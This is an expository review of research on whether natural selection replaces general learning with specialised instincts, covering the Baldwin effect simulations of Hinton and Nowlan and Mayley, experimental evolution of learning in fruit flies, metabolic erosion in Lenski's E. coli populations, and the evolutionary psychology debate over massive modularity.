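Hinton and Nowlan's imaginary organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. A gene has three forms, or alleles. One makes the connection, one leaves it out, and the third, written "?", installs a switch that the organism can set by learning. Only one arrangement of all 20 connections is any use, and an organism with 19 right does no better than one with none. Blind search would have to test about a million genotypes (2²⁰) to find it. They compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack.

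Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, gives the details of the set-up. The population has 1,000 members. At the start, a quarter of the alleles are right, a quarter are wrong and half are learnable. Each organism gets up to 1,000 trials, and on each trial it sets all its switches at random. If it finds the good arrangement on trial *i*, it keeps the settings, and its fitness is

*F* = 1 + 19 × (1000 − *i*) / 1000.

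An organism that never finds the arrangement has a fitness of 1, and one that finds it almost at once has a fitness near 20.

A single wrong allele makes success impossible. The chance of having none among 20 genes is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, so roughly three organisms in the first generation have any chance of learning the solution. Those few are enough, because an organism with ten right alleles and ten learnable ones has an average fitness of 7.9, compared with 1 for organisms with a wrong allele, and its offspring spread. Wrong alleles disappear first. Selection then favours organisms with fewer learnable alleles, because they find the solution sooner.

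Evolution without learning never solved the problem. Even if an organism had all 20 connections right, mating with an ordinary one would have broken up the combination in its offspring. Hinton and Nowlan calculated that such an organism would leave, on average, fewer than one equally good offspring without learning and more than one with it.

Learnable alleles became rarer but never vanished, and the formula explains why. The table below gives the expected fitness of organisms with no wrong alleles and the gain from replacing one more learnable allele with the right one.

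| Learnable alleles left | Expected fitness | Gain from replacing one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 7.87 | 48% |
| 5 | 19.39 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 19.92 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 19.96 | 0.1% |

An organism with one switch needs two trials on average, and one with no switches succeeds on its first, so replacing the last switch saves one trial in 1,000. Mayley scores a fully inherited network as needing no trials, which raises this last gain to about 0.2 per cent. Hinton and Nowlan themselves noticed that selection hardly favoured fixing the last few connections.

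Mayley reports that Inman Harvey attributes the leftover alleles to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next. As a rough rule, chance outweighs selection when an advantage is smaller than one divided by the population size. For 1,000 organisms that threshold is 0.1 per cent, about the advantage the last replacement gives. The simulation also had no mutation, so if the right allele at one position vanished from the population, it could not return. A larger population with mutation would replace more of the leftover alleles.

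The same threshold applies to the earlier example of a world with 1,000 cases. With a general-purpose capacity in place, an adaptation to the 67th most common case adds just under 0.001 to fitness. In a population of 1,000, selection would therefore stop at roughly 66 adaptations even if they had no drawbacks, and the general-purpose capacity would still be worth having. In a population of 10,000, selection could continue to roughly 667 adaptations. These would leave only 5 per cent of encounters uncovered, which is few enough for the adaptations to displace the general-purpose capacity. If the example is any guide, displacement should go further in species with very large populations, such as many insects, than in large mammals.

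In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning lowers an organism's fitness only through the trials it uses, so the reduction shrinks as less is left to learn. The displacement argument assumes a reduction that does not shrink. Suppose that maintaining the ability to learn lowered fitness by 1 per cent, however little was learned. An organism with one switch left to learn could not drop the ability straight away, because without learning it would lose the whole solution. It would first have to inherit the last connection, which would raise fitness by 0.1 per cent. Only then could a mutation that removed the ability to learn recover the 1 per cent. Selection cannot favour the first step for the sake of the second. Displacement can therefore stall when it is nearly complete, leaving the population with an ability that it hardly uses and that still lowers its fitness.

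Hinton and Nowlan also pointed out that a learner has to recognise the good arrangement when it finds it, so that ability must evolve before learning can guide evolution. They conceded that the effect matters only where selection would otherwise have no gradual path to follow. Biologists who think most adaptations can improve by small steps have little reason to invoke it.

### What learning costs and what it hides

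Mayley examined why selection replaces learning with instinct. He listed learning's disadvantages as the energy it uses, the mistakes it involves, and the time an animal spends performing badly while it learns. In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney added that learning depends on luck, because an animal may never have the experience it needs. He used these disadvantages to argue against the "seductive sentiment" that evolution always selects for more powerful, general-purpose learning.

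In Mayley's account, an animal that learns a behaviour has the fitness of one born with it, minus the fitness lost in learning. Once learners have taken over a population, as Baldwin described, every animal performs the behaviour, and animals differ only in how much fitness they lose by learning it. Those born closer to the behaviour lose less, and this difference is then the only thing that drives assimilation.

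When learning carries no penalty, successful learning hides genetic differences from selection. Mayley named this the "hiding effect" in 1997, but the scoring in his 1996 simulations already illustrates it. An organism is a string of 20 digits, its fitness is the number of digits that are right, and learning can correct one of them. An organism born with 19 right learns the last one and scores 20, the same as an organism born with all 20 right, so selection doesn't favour the fully inherited version. If learning carries a penalty of 0.5, the scores become 19.5 and 20, and the inherited version has an advantage again.

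Bennati and colleagues observed a similar difference in their foraging simulation. When animals could learn which actions to take but kept the skill they were born with, selection fixed inherited aptitudes faster than in a population without learning. When animals could also improve the skill itself, selection fixed these aptitudes more slowly, because an animal's success no longer depended directly on what it had inherited. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a population of networks to recognise patterns and found that genes evolved slowly with no learning or too much, and fastest with an intermediate amount. Whether learning speeds up evolution overall remains unsettled. Pagliuca (2023), in *Learning and evolution*, lists well over a dozen studies in which it does and about ten in which it gives no advantage or slows evolution.

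The hiding effect means that the best general-purpose capacities are the hardest to replace. An inherited shortcut can displace learning only if learning is good enough to keep the population alive but burdensome enough for the shortcut to give an advantage.

It also needs the shortcut to be within reach of mutation. Mayley calls this requirement neighbourhood correlation: behaviours a short step apart in learning must also be a short step apart in the genes. He built an example where they are not. If a string of genes contains an even number of 1s, the organism's traits are a copy of it. If the number is odd, every digit is flipped. Suppose the best traits are 1111 and an organism has genes 1000, which give it traits 0111. Learning has to change only one digit, but the genes for 1111 are 1111, three mutations away. The organism starts with three correct traits, but has two after the first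 of those mutations and one after the second, so selection acts against both steps. The population can go on learning the behaviour indefinitely without assimilating it.

Real brains probably contain both kinds of case. A bird's fear of snakes may depend on a few connections that genes can strengthen directly. Mayley found it very hard to imagine English as an inherited trait, even if the language never changed. Mayley thought it would be better for selection to produce a tendency to acquire language, with the details learned. A general-purpose capacity keeps its advantage wherever it produces solutions that no small genetic change can reproduce.

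### When experience beats a fixed response

Hinton and Nowlan set aside the most familiar argument for learning, which is that parts of the environment are unpredictable. The behavioural ecologist David Stephens worked out what kind of unpredictability favours learning. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarise his 1991 conclusion that learning is advantageous when events change between generations but are regular within one.

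Suppose a bird can eat red or blue berries, and one kind is poisonous. If red berries are safe in every generation, a bird born preferring red does better than a learner because it avoids the mistakes made while learning. If the safe colour changes between generations but stays the same throughout each bird's life, an inherited preference will sometimes be wrong, but a bird can learn from one bad meal which colour to avoid. If the safe colour changes at random from one berry to the next, learning is useless too, because past meals don't help a bird predict which berry is safe. Change can therefore be too slow or too fast to favour learning. New situations that arrive faster than selection can respond, as in the earlier example, favour a general-purpose capacity only if they last long enough for an animal to use what it learns.

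Stephens later stated the condition, with Aimee Dunlap, as a comparison between two quantities that experimenters can control. One is how certain it is that a particular action is best. The other is how reliable experience is as a guide to the best action. In the simplest version, red is the safe colour in a fraction *p* of generations, and a bird's experience points to the right colour with probability *r*. A bird that always eats red is right with probability *p*. A bird that follows its experience is right with probability *r*. Learning wins if

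*r* > *p*,

and if learning has a cost, *r* has to exceed *p* by at least that cost, measured as a share of what a right choice is worth.

A cleverer bird that weighs its experience against an inherited preference does no better than one that always follows the preference. Suppose red is safe in 80 per cent of generations and experience is 70 per cent reliable. Even when experience points to blue, red is still more likely to be safe (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 against 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14), so the bird should ignore what it has learned. Several experiences can change the answer, provided the safe colour does not change in the meantime. A bird that follows the majority of five independent experiences, each 70 per cent reliable, is right 84 per cent of the time and beats the fixed preference, although it has to gather those experiences first. Long-lived animals can therefore profit from learning where short-lived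 ones cannot.

The condition limits the premise that a special-case adaptation does better than general ability on the situation it evolved for, which holds only where *p* is greater than *r*. Where *r* is greater, an inherited response may still evolve before good learning does, but it would not displace learning that already works. The same animal should therefore have instincts for situations where *p* is greater and learn about those where *r* is greater.

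Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, simulated the evolution of learning in animals that judge foods made of several ingredients, some nourishing and some poisonous. The environment switches at random between two states in which the ingredients have different values. Each animal starts life with estimates halfway between the values in the two states. Its learning rate, which is how strongly each meal changes those estimates, evolves over generations. After each generation, the best tenth of the population survives and mutated copies of the survivors replace the rest.

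A higher learning rate evolved when the two states were more different, because the inherited estimate was then further from the truth. A lower rate evolved when the information from each meal was noisy. With similar states and very noisy information, the rate fell to about zero, and the animals kept their inherited estimate for life. As switches between the states became more common, the learning rate rose quickly, then declined to zero. When switches were very frequent, an animal that tried to follow them would always have been late, so a fixed middle estimate did better.

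In this simulation, selection replaced learning with a single average response that was mediocre in both states, and no special-case adaptations accumulated. A species that has lost a learning ability may therefore have lost it because experience stopped being informative.

The researchers also gave the animals a body and let them search for food, while selection shaped the network that controlled movement. The learning rate still increased with the difference between the two states. Some animals evolved an odd arrangement in which the learning part of the network got the value of every ingredient backwards and the inherited part, which controlled movement, reversed it again, so neither part worked alone. Selection cannot simply delete the general component once the specialised component depends on it, which is a further reason to doubt that the two are always alternatives for the same function.

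### How many adaptations a genome can hold

The displacement argument depends on special-case adaptations being able to keep accumulating. They all have to come from one genome, which holds a limited amount of information. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calls the mismatch between the genome's size and the brain's complexity a genomic bottleneck.

In some animals, the genome is large enough to specify every connection between neurons. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that its genome could carry up to 200 million bits of information. A complete table of the connections takes at most 90,000 bits, so the genome could hold it more than 2,000 times over. The human genome holds only around a billion bits,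 while the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, and a list of their connections might need a million billion bits. By this estimate, the human genome is between 100,000 and a million times too small to hold that list.

Such estimates probably exaggerate the gap. A plain list of all the connections in a mouse brain would take about 10 terabytes, but *Constructive connectomics*, a 2022 paper on how nerve fibres find their targets, points out that this figure treats every conceivable wiring pattern as possible. Brains grow by regular processes, so most patterns could never arise. Genes do not have to list connections if they can supply rules for making them. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, and it is the same length for a hundred neurons as for a billion.

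Such simple rules do not produce a spider's web or a rat's fear of foxes. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore tested how far they could compress a network that performs a specific task. They trained one network, with about 600,000 connection strengths, to recognise handwritten digits. A second, much smaller network, which stood for the genome, had to generate those strengths from labels attached to each pair of neurons. The researchers alternated between training the large network on the task and fitting the small one to the result. When the small network was 322 times more compact than the large one, the network it generated recognised 94 per cent of new digits without training, against about 98 per cent for the fully trained original. At 1,038 times compression, accuracy was 79 per cent. Shuffling the generated connections reduced accuracy to chance, which showed that the small network had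 captured the arrangement of the strengths as well as their overall mixture.

They had hoped that compression would force the small network to keep only broadly useful features, but this did not happen with the digits. A network that started with the compressed digit solution learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. With a harder set of colour photographs, the result was mixed. The first two layers of the compressed network, which respond to simple visual features, helped a new network learn to read house numbers, but the last two layers hindered it. Limited storage alone does not turn a specialised adaptation into a general-purpose ability, though it may do so for the parts that many tasks share.

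The same paper includes a small model of competition in which an animal's chance of surviving each period depends on how well it performs at that moment. Animals born with the skill completely replaced those that had to learn it from nothing, within several dozen generations. This result depends on both kinds eventually reaching the same level. Zador had made the same comparison in words, between a species that reaches 98 per cent of its adult performance at birth and one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. He added that the learner can win if learning takes it to a higher level, as when an animal inherits a tendency to look for trees and has to learn where the fruit is. The animals that win in the model can still learn, so competition there eliminates only those that start from nothing.

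Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate, and he does not use the bottleneck as an argument against instincts. He cites closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. A small difference between two genomes is evidently enough to produce a complicated difference in behaviour.

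The bottleneck prevents genes from specifying each connection in a large brain separately, but it does not determine how many instincts a species can have. That number depends on how much information each instinct needs, which nobody has measured. If, hypothetically, 1 per cent of a billion-bit genome (ten million bits) were available for special-case adaptations, it could hold 10,000 of them at 1,000 bits each, or 100 at 100,000 bits each. The 473 adaptations that would have made the general-purpose capacity redundant in the world of 1,000 cases would fit if each needed less than about 21,000 bits. Instincts can also share parts. An animal that already recognises moving shapes needs little more information to flee from one and chase another, so the hundredth instinct may need much less new information than the first.

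Selection may stop favouring new adaptations before the genome runs out of room for them. In the world of 1,000 cases, only 66 adaptations were worth having alongside the general-purpose capacity, and even at 100,000 bits each they would occupy less than 1 per cent of a billion-bit genome.

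## Selection experiments on learning and on unused abilities, from 2000

Biologists can test two premises of the displacement argument by keeping animals or microbes in controlled conditions for many generations. The first is that an ability to learn lowers an animal's fitness even when the animal isn't using it, and the second is that an ability disappears once it is no longer useful. Fruit flies suit experiments on learning because a generation takes only two weeks, and bacteria suit experiments on lost abilities because they divide several times a day. No experiment of this kind has shown a set of instincts replacing a broad ability to reason.

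### Breeding flies that learn

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept flies for 51 generations in conditions that favoured learning. In each generation, 150 adults from each population could lay eggs on a jelly made with orange juice or one made with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the two contained quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. The researchers then supplied fresh jellies without quinine. Six hours after the start, they began collecting eggs for the next generation, but only from the fruit that had not been bitter, so a fly that remembered which fruit to avoid left more offspring.

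The bitter fruit alternated from one generation to the next, so an inherited preference for orange would have been right only half the time, whereas experience was always a reliable guide. By Stephens's condition, selection should strongly favour learning. Eight populations evolved under these conditions, and eight control populations were never exposed to quinine.

At the start, the flies showed no detectable learning in this test. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) dates the first marked improvement to about generation 15. The flies' preference before training did not change. According to *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, Kawecki's review of these experiments, the control flies could learn as much with enough training. The selected flies learned faster and still avoided the correct fruit after three hours, while the control flies forgot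 most of what they had learned within an hour.

Mery found that the selected flies learned better with apple and tomato as well as with orange and pineapple. In another test, the researchers gave flies a puff of one odour while shaking them violently, then a second odour without shaking. The selected flies were better at avoiding the first odour afterwards, and with repeated training they still remembered it better a day later. Mery, Pont and colleagues (2007), in *Experimental evolution of olfactory memory in Drosophila melanogaster*, studied these changes in memory.

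Selecting flies on one narrow task improved an ability that also helped them with other tasks, which complicates the idea that a recurrent problem produces a specialised adaptation. But every test involved linking a smell with something unpleasant, so the flies had become better at a fairly broad kind of learning, not necessarily at learning in general.

### What better learning costs

The displacement argument holds only if the ability to learn reduces fitness even when there is little to learn. Mery and Kawecki tested this by putting eggs from their populations into vials with eggs from a white-eyed strain and supplying too little food for all the larvae. According to Kawecki's review, control flies made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their vials, but flies selected for learning made up only about 55 per cent in theirs. The larvae had never had to choose between orange and pineapple,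 so effort spent on that task cannot explain the difference. Crosses between populations also ruled out inbreeding as the cause.

When conditions were good, the selected flies survived to adulthood as often as the controls, developed at the same speed and laid as many eggs when young. Later they aged faster, and their lives were shorter than the controls' by 15 per cent in females and 10 per cent in males. Kawecki thinks this matters little in nature, where flies rarely reach old age, and that the weakness of the larvae matters much more. The disadvantage of better learning therefore depends heavily on how scarce food is, and a single figure such as the 0.05 in the worked example is a simplification.

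Learning can also put an animal at a disadvantage each time it uses the ability. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, set out to compare flies that repeatedly had to learn with flies of the same genotype that did not. Mery's thesis reports that the selected lines were at a disadvantage both from having the better ability and from using it. Only the disadvantage from having the ability supports the premise that the burden stays the same when the ability is used less.

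Selection for other traits can make learning worse. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found that flies from populations selected for long life had almost 40 per cent lower learning ability early in life. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* reports a similar decline in flies that had adapted to poor food. In that same experiment, selection for learning had no detectable effect, so flies do not always evolve better learning when it would help them. No instinct had replaced learning in either case, so neither decline was displacement.

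In another experiment, reported by The New York Times (2014), Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced male flies into monogamy, so the males no longer had to fight off rivals or choose among females. After a few dozen generations, the flies had become worse at learning. In an earlier experiment described in Kawecki's review, males and females spent two weeks together instead of 18 hours, and after 21 generations the males had become better at learning to recognise unreceptive females. Together, these experiments suggest that learning ability rises or falls within a few dozen generations, depending on how much use the flies have for it. The decline under monogamy was not displacement either, because the change in mating system, rather than a specialised adaptation, reduced the need for learning.

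### When the best choice never changes

In the 2002 experiment, the fruit favoured by selection kept changing. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) kept it the same for 47 generations, selecting some populations for laying eggs on orange and others for laying them on pineapple. Half of the populations in each group first encountered quinine in the other fruit and could learn to avoid that fruit, while the rest had only their inherited preference. Each of the four regimes began with eight populations, and eight control populations were selected for orange and pineapple in alternate generations.

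Learning improved in the populations exposed to quinine, although the best choice never changed. Under Stephens's condition, a fixed response should do better in that case, but the condition assumes that an animal can have a complete inherited preference, which these flies lacked. They laid 58 per cent of their eggs on orange at the start, and after nearly 50 generations no population was close to laying all its eggs on the right fruit, so learning could still make up some of the difference. Mery and Kawecki point out that learning would lose its advantage if the inherited preference became complete, but could keep it permanently if flies are unable to evolve such a strong preference.

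The opportunity to learn also affected the inherited preference for the selected fruit, making it weaker in the populations selected for orange and stronger in those selected for pineapple. At generation 46, untrained flies from the pineapple populations that had been exposed to quinine laid 45 to 52 per cent of their eggs on pineapple. In the pineapple populations without quinine, the figure was 41 to 43 per cent, almost the same as at the start.

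Kawecki's explanation is that learning changes undecided flies most. A fly that already strongly prefers the good fruit has little left to learn, and one that strongly prefers the bad fruit rarely tries the good one. The flies began with a slight preference for orange, so learning affected the two groups differently. The hypothetical figures below compare two flies in each situation.

| Good fruit | Inherited preference for it | Preference after learning | Difference between the two flies |
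|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 60% and 70% | 75% and 80% | Falls from 10 points to 5 |
| Pineapple | 30% and 40% | 35% and 52% | Rises from 10 points to 17 |

Selection acts on where flies lay their eggs. When orange is the good fruit, learning makes the two flies more alike and weakens selection on their genes, which is Mayley's hiding effect. When pineapple is the good fruit, learning exaggerates the genetic difference and strengthens selection. With learning, an inherited preference may therefore evolve faster when it is far from the best choice and more slowly as it approaches it.

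Kawecki presents this as a hypothesis, and one result fits it badly. Flies from the pineapple populations that had been exposed to quinine avoided pineapple when trained to. But when trained to avoid orange, as in every generation of the experiment, they showed no detectable response during the hours that counted for breeding. If they were not learning at that stage, it is hard to see how learning could have strengthened their inherited preference. Mery and Kawecki suggest that the response may have been stronger early in the experiment or limited to a few flies. An insecticide accident at generation 27 destroyed 14 of the 39 remaining populations, so the later comparison for pineapple relies on four populations in each group.

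### Learning better from one kind of clue

Dunlap and Stephens tested the condition directly in fruit flies. In 2009 they varied how reliable experience was and how fixed the best choice was. In 2014 they studied what animals learn most easily. *"Prepared learning" in bats* (2016), a blog post, explains that the 2014 experiment used two egg-laying sites that differed in smell and colour. In some populations colour was the better guide to which site had contained quinine, and in others smell was. After 40 generations, the flies learned better about the clue that had been more reliable in their own population. Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL, 2014) that the model had predicted this result.

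These flies had evolved something between an instinct and a general ability. They still had to learn which colour or smell to avoid, but they inherited a readiness to learn from one type of clue. Rats have similar biases. Mery's thesis describes a 1966 experiment in which rats learned to avoid a sweet drink when it made them ill, but not when they got a shock to the feet. Learning can therefore become more specialised without instincts replacing it.

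The result also limits what we can conclude from the 2002 experiment. Mery and Kawecki's flies laid their eggs in complete darkness, so colour could not help them, and the later tests with other fruits and with shaking also relied on smell. Since learning about smell and learning about colour can evolve separately, the selected flies may have been no better than the controls at learning about colours. Dunlap's laboratory had kept some of its evolved flies to study questions such as how far their learning generalised and what drawbacks it had. According to *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page on the laboratory's website, those populations died out when the laboratory closed during the pandemic.

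### Two ways to lose an unused ability

Selection may remove an unused ability, or mutations may gradually destroy it. Selection may act against the ability because it uses energy or because of antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a gene variant that helps with one task harms performance on another.

An unused ability can disappear much faster when it lowers fitness than when mutations alone destroy it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the ability lowers fitness by 5 per cent, that 1 individual in 10,000 lacks it, and that offspring simply inherit its presence or absence. Individuals without the ability become the majority in under 200 generations. If the ability instead does not affect fitness and mutations destroy it in 1 of every 10,000 births, about 7,000 generations pass before half the population has lost it.

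Even occasional use can protect an ability that has no cost. The general-purpose capacity in the worked example, which solved half of its encounters at a cost of 0.05, paid for itself only while more than a tenth of encounters were uncovered. Without that cost, selection in a large population only has to remove damaged versions faster than mutations create them, which requires roughly

0.5 × *U* > 0.0001,

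or one uncovered encounter in 5,000. In the world where each case is half as common as the one before, this means that adaptations would have to cover the 13 most common cases before the capacity decayed. But only the first eight were worth having. The capacity that was displaced in that world would have survived if it had been free to keep.

Displacement therefore depends much more on selection against abilities that reduce fitness than on mutations that damage unused ones. If keeping an ability substantially reduces fitness, replicate populations should tend to lose it early and in similar ways. Loss through accumulated mutations should be slower, though populations with high mutation rates should lose the ability much faster than others.

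### Bacteria with only one food

The long-term evolution experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 allows this comparison. Twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* live in flasks where glucose is the only food the ancestral bacteria could use. Each day the researchers move a hundredth of each culture to a fresh flask, where the bacteria double between six and seven times. Some populations became "mutators" when faults in DNA repair raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold.

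Cooper and Lenski reported in 2000 that, after up to 20,000 generations, the bacteria had lost much of their ability to use foods other than glucose. They had used a dye test to measure respiration on many foods. Leiby and Marx (2014) explain in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* that the losses appeared early and in parallel, when the bacteria were adapting to glucose fastest. Mutators had lost only slightly more than the others. Both findings pointed to antagonistic pleiotropy.

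Leiby and Marx repeated the dye test and got similar results. But respiration had also fallen on glucose, even though the bacteria had become about 70 per cent fitter on it by generation 20,000. The bacteria had apparently become worse at changing the colour of the dye, whatever the food. Leiby and Marx therefore measured how fast the bacteria grew on each food. The table counts pairings of one strain with one food. It uses their published totals, and subtraction where they gave no separate figure.

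| Generations | Mutation rate | Grew faster than ancestor | Grew more slowly | Share that grew more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| 20,000 | High | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| 50,000 | Normal | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| 50,000 | High | 39 | 115 | 75% |

Bacteria with normal mutation rates still grew faster than their ancestors in most cases after 50,000 generations, while the mutators, which had higher mutation rates, had declined on most foods. This difference suggests that accumulated mutations were the main cause of the declines. Many random mutations make proteins less stable, and unstable proteins often work better in cooler conditions, so recovery at a lower temperature would also point to accumulated mutations. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, mutators grew again in 35 of the 61 cases where they had stopped growing, compared with only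 6 of 23 for the other strains.

Selection still caused some of the losses. All the populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early in the experiment, and Leiby and Marx accept this as an example of antagonistic pleiotropy. They note that only tests of individual mutations could establish the cause of each decline. Vaughn Cooper, the first author of the 2000 study, responded in a 2014 commentary, *The Origins of Specialization*. He describes most of the earlier changes as side effects of selection that broadened growth in some conditions and narrowed it in others.

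The bacteria probably used some of these abilities more than it seemed. *E. coli* releases acetate as it grows, and dead cells leak other substances. After 20,000 generations, the strongest and most widespread improvement was on acetate. In the calculation above, very occasional use was enough to preserve an ability that had no disadvantage, so an environment has to be extremely uniform for such an ability to go completely unused.

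Other microbes specialise much faster. *Simultaneous optimization of lignocellulosic sugar catabolism via systematic laboratory evolution*, a 2026 study of the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*, reports that selection on a single sugar led to losses in functions not under selection. Strains that evolved on arabinose grew up to 4.1 times as fast on it as the starting strain. Leiby and Marx write that populations can specialise within tens or hundreds of generations when they have several foods at once or when conditions differ from place to place. Selection then acts on several abilities at the same time, and improving one can directly harm another.

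It is hard to predict which abilities will conflict. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* starts from the principle that similar tasks interfere with each other less than different ones. Leiby and Marx tested this with a computer model of *E. coli*'s metabolism. Contrary to expectation, the bacteria's ability to use a food was no safer from decline if they process that food much as they process glucose, and no more harmed by mutation if using it requires more DNA beyond what glucose requires.

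The bacterial results do not transfer easily to learning. The ability to digest one more sugar is closer to a special-case adaptation than to a general-purpose capacity, and keeping it may be very little burden to a bacterium. Brains are a much greater burden. Kawecki notes that the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. It is therefore more plausible that animals would lose learning because of the burden of maintaining it than that bacteria would lose most of the abilities Leiby and Marx measured for that reason. The larvae that competed poorly for scarce food are better evidence for this kind of loss. However, many genes involved in learning probably have other functions, and selection would keep preserving those genes even if animals stopped learning.

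### Plasticity in stable environments

Experiments on other kinds of plasticity have given mixed results. *Plasticity predicts evolution in a marine alga* followed populations for 400 generations. In one changing environment, plasticity increased in 11 of 16 lineages. In a stable environment with ordinary carbon dioxide levels, it stayed the same in 12 lineages and increased in the other four. In a stable environment with high carbon dioxide, it fell in 10 of 16, although the researchers thought poor growth in the ancestors might have made it only appear to fall.

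Flies have also kept most of their plasticity in the laboratory. *Environmental heterogeneity does not affect levels of phenotypic plasticity in natural populations* compared newly caught flies with a population that had lived in the laboratory for more than 100 generations. The two were about equally plastic in almost every trait, and only development time was less plastic in the laboratory flies. If plasticity had reduced these organisms' fitness by several per cent, selection could have removed it within a few hundred generations of stable conditions. Its persistence suggests a smaller reduction, unless the populations lacked the genetic variation for selection to act on.

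Copepods, which are small crustaceans, did become less flexible as they adapted. *Loss of transcriptional plasticity but sustained adaptive capacity after adaptation* reports that copepods adapted to warmer, more acidic water adjusted their gene activity less when conditions changed. When food was short, they laid 67 per cent fewer eggs than copepods from ordinary conditions, and 70 per cent fewer survived. This resembles displacement more closely than the results from algae and flies do, because the lineage became better suited to one environment and less able to cope with others. But the copepods might also have done badly with little food because they needed more energy in the warm, acidic water.

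### What a test of displacement would need

A direct test would start with animals that already learn well. Researchers would give them a problem that an inherited response can solve, then measure whether their ability to learn about other problems declined as that response spread through the population. They would also need comparison populations in which the best response kept changing, so that learning stayed useful.

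Mery and Kawecki's 2004 experiment had several of these parts, but its starting population showed no detectable learning in the test, so there was little learning to lose. The inherited preference also never became strong enough to make learning unnecessary. Flies from the 2002 populations, which had already evolved better learning, would have been a better starting point. The researchers could have kept orange as the right fruit and used apple and tomato to check for a wider loss of learning. If better learning lowered fitness by 5 per cent, the loss might be visible 200 generations after an inherited preference had made learning unnecessary. At two weeks per generation, that would take nearly eight years.

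## The dispute over specialised mental mechanisms, 1987 to 2017

Psychologists can't breed humans for 200 generations to test whether they lose the ability to learn, so they have mostly based their arguments about the human mind on what natural selection could have built. In 1987 the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, published a chapter that shaped much of this debate. Evolutionary psychology treats mental mechanisms as adaptations to problems our ancestors faced. Cosmides, Tooby and the anthropologist Donald Symons argued that selection favours many domain-specific mechanisms over a few domain-general ones.

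Philosophers call the boldest version of this view massive modularity. A module, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor described it in 1983, accepts only certain kinds of information, works quickly and automatically, and has no access to most of the information in the rest of the mind. Fodor thought that perception works this way but reasoning does not. According to massive modularity, specialised mechanisms also do most of our reasoning, for example about food, partners and cheats.

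In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), Cosmides and Tooby reject the older view that humans lost their instincts and evolved general-purpose learning and reasoning instead. On that view, general abilities would have displaced specialised ones, the reverse of the displacement this report considers. Cosmides and Tooby side with the psychologist William James, who argued in 1892 that humans behave more flexibly than other animals because they have more instincts.

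### The case for specialists

Different problems have different standards of success. Cosmides and Tooby imagine a woman engineered to make every choice by the standards for nutritious food, who then chooses a pizza or a giant chocolate bar as her partner. They conclude that the mind needs at least one program for each kind of problem with its own standard of success, and they think there are hundreds or perhaps thousands of these. *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, by the philosopher Michael Wheeler and the psychologist Anthony Atkinson, quotes a similar argument from Symons. He argued that "there is no such thing as a general problem", so nothing could solve problems in general, just as no kitchen device could do every job from grilling to freezing.

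A general learner also has too many possible actions to consider. Evolutionary psychologists call this combinatorial explosion, because the possibilities multiply with every step. Suppose an animal can do any of ten things at each step, and only one sequence of six steps leads to food. There are a million possible sequences. If inherited knowledge rules out all but two actions at each step, only 64 remain.

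General rules of reasoning cannot narrow the search like this, because rules that apply to every subject cannot contain information about any particular one. Cosmides and Tooby write that such rules achieve their breadth "only at the price of broad ineptitude". An animal can use logic to work out what follows from its beliefs, but it cannot learn from logic that nausea usually comes from something it ate recently, and more often from an unfamiliar food than a familiar one. The mechanism behind food aversions has those assumptions built in.

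A specialised mechanism should find an answer faster or more reliably than a general one, even where the general one could also find it. For example, the human visual system corrects for natural changes in daylight, so a banana looks yellow at both noon and sunset, even though at sunset it reflects far more red light than yellow. The correction fails under sodium street lamps, which make red, green and blue cars all look a muddy brown. Our ancestors never saw by that kind of light, so selection could not have adapted the correction to it.

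Selection can favour a mechanism despite such failures. Cosmides and Tooby (1995), in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*, a revision of their 1987 chapter, explain that a trait only has to be an advantage on average, given how often it helps or harms and by how much. An animal that walks around every tree too dense to see through may waste a little energy 999 times in 1,000. The habit is still an advantage if a leopard's attack on the remaining occasion would do more than 999 times as much harm as one detour.

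The best-known evidence comes from a reasoning test called the Wason selection task. People see four cards and decide which to turn over to test whether the cards break a rule of the form "if P, then Q". The correct choices are the card showing P and the card showing that Q is false. People often fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, and they do no better with some everyday subjects. Cosmides and others found that people do well when the rule is a social contract, such as "if you take the benefit, you must pay the cost", and the task is to catch cheats.

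In another version, the researchers switched the two halves of the rule, so that one pair of cards was the logically correct choice and the other pair would expose a cheat. People overwhelmingly chose the pair that would expose a cheat. Wheeler and Atkinson think this suggests a specialised mechanism, though they note that a general rule nobody has identified could produce the same result.

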